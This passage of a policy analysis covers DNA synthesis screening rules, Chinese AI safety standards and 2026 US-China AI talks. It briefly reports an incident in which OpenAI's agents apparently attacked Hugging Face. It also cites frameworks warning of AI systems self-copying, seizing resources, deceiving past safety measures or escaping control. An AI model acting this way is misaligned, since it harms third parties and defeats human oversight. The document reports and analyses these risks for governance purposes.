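Average compliance is a poor measure of how well screening works. Suppose 95 of 100 suppliers screen orders, and each of them stops 90 per cent of dangerous ones. If a malicious buyer picked a supplier at random, his order would have a 14.5 per cent chance of getting through: 5 percentage points from suppliers that do not screen and 9.5 from mistakes by those that do. If he knew which five did not screen, he could order from one of them, and screening by the other 95 would not affect him.

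The real figures are probably much worse than in this example. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that outsiders can identify screening practices at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Many are in low- and middle-income countries where, according to the paper, governments have often yet to consider screening, rather than having rejected it.

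The example also suggests why it helps to have "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a malicious buyer cannot easily find out which suppliers might let an order through. If most suppliers screen and report suspicious orders, a buyer who guesses wrong even once may be visited by the police. Monrad and colleagues make strategic ambiguity one of their goals for 2030. The others are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90 per cent recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and that legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily.

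Strategic ambiguity about which suppliers screen orders conflicts with certification. Grant recipients need to know which suppliers the government has approved, and any list they can consult also reveals which suppliers it has not. A supplier missing from the list may still screen orders, but nobody has verified that it does. The best solution would be to have so few unapproved suppliers that the list reveals little, but a rule that applies only to federally funded buyers may not achieve that.

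### What critics and supporters say about the policy

The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that receive no federal research money. The text says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nothing enforces this. A terrorist group is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the direct requirement applies mostly to people who are not the main worry, although it does cover the occasional scientist who might misuse a university laboratory.

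Supporters expect the policy to affect other buyers too, because a supplier that has bought verified software and trained its staff for federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes so, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*. This seems likely for large suppliers that sell to many universities. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost, and a malicious buyer would look for such a supplier.

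Esvelt also criticises the minimum length of 50 nucleotides, because a buyer might spread shorter pieces over several suppliers. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening only long sequences is no longer sufficient, and are supporting work on screening shorter ones. A lower minimum would catch more, but shorter sequences are harder to attribute to a particular organism, so suppliers would probably have to review more harmless orders. Sharing warnings between suppliers would help too, since each one normally sees only its own orders.

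Older machines are another gap, because the rule on benchtop machines applies to new ones, and the many that laboratories already have will go on working without authorisation. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. Gronvall raised this objection, and added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop machines necessary to their goals, but as far as they know nobody works on it full-time.

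NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the White House did not provide enough to cover them. Drew Endy of Stanford University noted that NIST has much to do in little time and no guarantee of funding. A shortage would do more damage here than in NIST's voluntary testing of AI models, because suppliers cannot comply with a requirement to use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. Esvelt expects universities' biosafety officers to have a heavy workload too.

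Even so, the critics mostly welcome the policy. Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Esvelt thought it would make DNA harder to misuse. Gronvall considers screening necessary but one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and preparing hospitals for pandemics. Those measures would also help against natural diseases and against attackers who never ordered synthetic DNA.

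### Bills in Congress

A law could cover private buyers and would be harder for a future president to reverse. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar is a co-sponsor. ChinaTalk describes a bipartisan House bill as narrower.

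The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the current legislation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. The rules would cover resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as suppliers, and NIST would test screeners on a range of sequences, including AI-designed ones.

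In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did Nobel laureates, national security experts and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, describes the signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support is welcome, but the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers. Even with screening, AI companies remain just as responsible for keeping their models from giving dangerous help.

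The DNA suppliers' support is more telling, since they would have to do the work. But many large suppliers already screen, so a universal rule would mostly raise their competitors' costs. It might also favour large companies over small ones. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) counters that uniform standards prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves, and that free screening tools keep compliance costs modest. Even with free tools, however, suppliers must pay experts to review flagged orders, so the number of false alarms will matter a great deal to small suppliers.

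Hovde and colleagues also cite a British analysis which found that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That figure depends on how often attacks would happen without screening, which nobody can measure well. If the benefits are proportional to the number of attacks, and the analysis assumed four times as many as would really occur, the return would fall to about 88 pence, less than the cost. If it assumed too few, the return would be higher than £3.50.

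California may act before Congress does. Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar requirements within the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A state law could cover buyers who have no federal grants, though a customer might still find a less careful supplier elsewhere.

### Parallel efforts in the UK and the EU

The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024, six months after the first American framework. The European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, which Zakaria and colleagues describe as a central part of biosecurity policy in all four jurisdictions. If their rules differ, a supplier that exports to several of them may have to run several checks on the same order. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, therefore recommends that the United States align its requirements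 with ISO standards and expand its industry of independent screening companies.

Hopkins also argues that American requirements could spread without a treaty. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet them, and may then screen its other customers too. Supporters of the November policy expect the same commercial pressure within the United States, and it has the same limit in both cases. A supplier with no American customers would lose nothing by ignoring the rules, so only its own government could make it screen.

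## China's AI standards and agreement between rival states

American purchasing rules can influence foreign DNA suppliers that want American customers, but not the Chinese companies that build frontier models. Those companies answer to the Chinese government, which has far more control over technical standards than Western governments do.

### How Chinese standards work

China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. Companies must follow mandatory standards, marked GB, which protect things like health, safety and national security. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract relies on them.

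Companies and universities supply many of the experts, but the state makes the final decisions. The Standardization Administration of China sets up the technical committees, approves recommended national standards and represents the country in ISO. The committee for cybersecurity, TC260, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

GB/T 45654-2025, which covers the security of generative AI services, is only a recommended standard, but it can be hard to ignore because the regulator assesses many chatbots before the public can use them. The 2024 TC260 document that preceded the standard set pass marks. For example, a chatbot had to refuse 95 per cent of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse. A standards body can evidently set numerical requirements when its government wants them, although ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing comparable.

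However, this pass mark would be too low for questions about weapons. If a chatbot answers 5 per cent of forbidden questions and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The document mainly covered illegal and politically forbidden content, where a single bad answer does much less harm.

### TC260's framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses catastrophic risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warns that models trained on broad scientific material could help extremists obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and so weaken existing controls. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training.

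The framework also covers the possibility of an AI system acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. It lists preventing loss of control among its principles and calls for humans to keep the final say.

The framework is guidance, carries no penalties of its own, and sets no limit on uplift. But the committee that wrote it also drafts standards that the regulator can use, so a warning in the framework could later become a requirement.

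### The Shanghai framework

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western frontier safety framework came out in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. Crossing the "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing the "red line" means suspending development or deployment.

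To classify a model, evaluators consider where people will use it, who or what could cause harm, and which capabilities would make that harm possible. They look at more than a test score, but they still have to judge how the three factors combine.

The laboratory published test results along with the framework. None of the models it tested crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said they would need more detailed threat modelling to reach a firmer conclusion. The reporting is candid, but it covers models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced.

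None of China's large commercial developers appears to have publicly adopted the framework. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing and risk management but set no capability thresholds. The Shanghai framework therefore shows that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but not that the companies with the strongest models would stop at a red line.

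### What the two countries have agreed in SC 42

China and the United States have worked together in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, since it began. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat, and the committee held its first plenary meeting in Beijing in 2018.

The committee has since published ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary, and ISO/IEC 42001, though publication does not prove that both countries voted for every text. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081-2024, and American companies advertise that they are certified to it. Auditors in both countries can therefore look for the same records.

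Neither document limits a model's capabilities. Both governments also see standards as an area of competition. CAISI has instructions to work for American dominance of international standards. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

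### Why terms are easier to agree than limits

Once most countries use a term, a country that insists on a different one mostly inconveniences itself. By contrast, a country that keeps to an agreed limit on dangerous capabilities has to delay a model or give up a lead, and much of the benefit is lost if its rival breaks the limit.

Inspection can make keeping the limit worth more to a government than breaking it. Suppose a government assigns 3 points to both sides keeping the limit, 2 to both breaking it, and 4 to breaking it while the rival keeps it. Suppose also that the rival will break the limit too if it discovers a violation. With a probability *p* of being found out, breaking the limit is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average. That is less than 3 only if *p* is more than one half, so under these assumptions inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations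 to make compliance worthwhile.

Two governments can use the same test methods without sharing their results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could share rules on sample sizes, margins of error and whether to test models with safeguards on. But neither would want to hand over its cyber or biological test questions, which could help the other side's attackers and reveal which threats worry its own experts.

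Definitions can also cause trouble when a rule depends on them. Before the autumn talks, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expected the US and China to start with basic terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, favours defining such models partly by training computation, at roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led from China, instead defines them by capability and deliberately sets no computing threshold.

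### The talks of autumn 2026

An earlier attempt at talks had little lasting effect. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

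In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The two sides differed mostly in their other comments at the time and in what they said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

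| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed on it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Shared safeguards | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military use | Humans must take part in decisions | AI in general must stay under human control |
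| Global rules | Opposition to "globalist regulation" | A central role for the United Nations |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the American claim about the term, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports Beijing's reply. The two governments could not agree on a name for the technology, which suggests that even a shared vocabulary may be hard to negotiate.

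The differences over substance matter more. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for stronger communication and coordination, which is a much looser commitment. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported that Trump had told leaders in Shenzhen the day before his announcement that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Guardrails between two countries may not count as globalist, but the remark makes an ambitious agreement less likely.

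The military understanding is also vague. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a target. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, so nobody can check which version the leaders meant.

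The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is a promising subject because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

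### A common definition of an incident

A channel is of little use if the two sides disagree about when to use it. GCSP proposes a standard definition of a critical AI incident, which would include:

- theft of model weights
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm
- failure of biological safeguards
- deception that gets past safety measures
- behaviour outside intended limits
- a significant loss of control.

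Companies would have about 72 hours to report one, the same as in New York's RAISE Act.

Part of the list is too broad. A chatbot that gives legal advice against its instructions has behaved "outside intended limits". If that happened once in every million conversations, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have to report 100 incidents a day, and the serious ones would be hard to find.

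Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest narrower triggers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would not cover a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would have covered the attack on Hugging Face if its servers had been in China.

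The definition also has to specify when the 72 hours start. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a limit counted from discovery would have expired on 23 July. A limit counted from the attack would have expired before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies a reason to investigate slowly unless the rule also sets a deadline for the investigation.

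Triolo points out that before the two governments could warn each other about serious AI incidents, each would need domestic rules that make AI companies report them. The United States has only state laws, with different deadlines. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model could help somebody design a pathogen without any network being breached.

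### Can a standard replace a treaty?

The case for using standards is largely practical, because an ISO standard needs no ratification. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US senators present, and the president opposes international regulation. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, also kept meeting through two changes of administration in Washington, while the US-China talks in Geneva did not continue after one.

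GCSP adds that aviation, nuclear power and public health introduced incident reporting before they had treaties on it. This is partly true, since nuclear power stations operated for about three decades before the 1986 convention on early notification of accidents, which followed Chernobyl. But all three fields now depend on treaties. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires states to tell the other members where their rules differ from international aviation standards. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. In these cases technical experts wrote the detailed rules, and a treaty gave other countries the right to expect compliance.

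The main objection to relying on standards is that neither side could verify the other's compliance. Suppose both countries adopted a standard under which no model may raise a novice's chance of success at a specified laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. To check a Chinese model, an American inspector would need to test it without its safeguards and confirm that it was the same model in use. A Chinese inspector would need the same access in California. Each government would see a risk that the other would use this access to steal its best model. Models with published weights are an exception, since anyone can download and test them, but those tests don't cover models whose weights a company keeps private.

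Computing power is easier to inspect than capability. If an AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a centre with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and inspectors could hardly overlook a building of that size. A site with 10,000 chips would take just under ten months and be easier to hide. Inspectors who counted chips in China would also learn how well American export controls were working, which gives Beijing a reason to keep them out. A small model trained specially on biology might be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

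A treaty would not solve this problem by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, and Washington could not have learned from the convention what Soviet laboratories were doing. An unverified treaty may still be worth more than an unverified standard, because breaking it has more serious diplomatic consequences.

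Standards can therefore replace the parts of a treaty that each side would follow anyway, such as common terms, test methods and incident report formats, but not a promise to hold back a profitable or militarily useful model. They could make such a promise easier to write, since negotiators who wanted to limit uplift would need an agreed way to measure it.

Countries can do a lot even without a treaty. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in cross-border information sharing and joint exercises. Its contributors include experts from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. It calls for coordinated checks on whether safety commitments are kept, but it leaves out military AI, where rival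 states have the most reason to refuse inspection.
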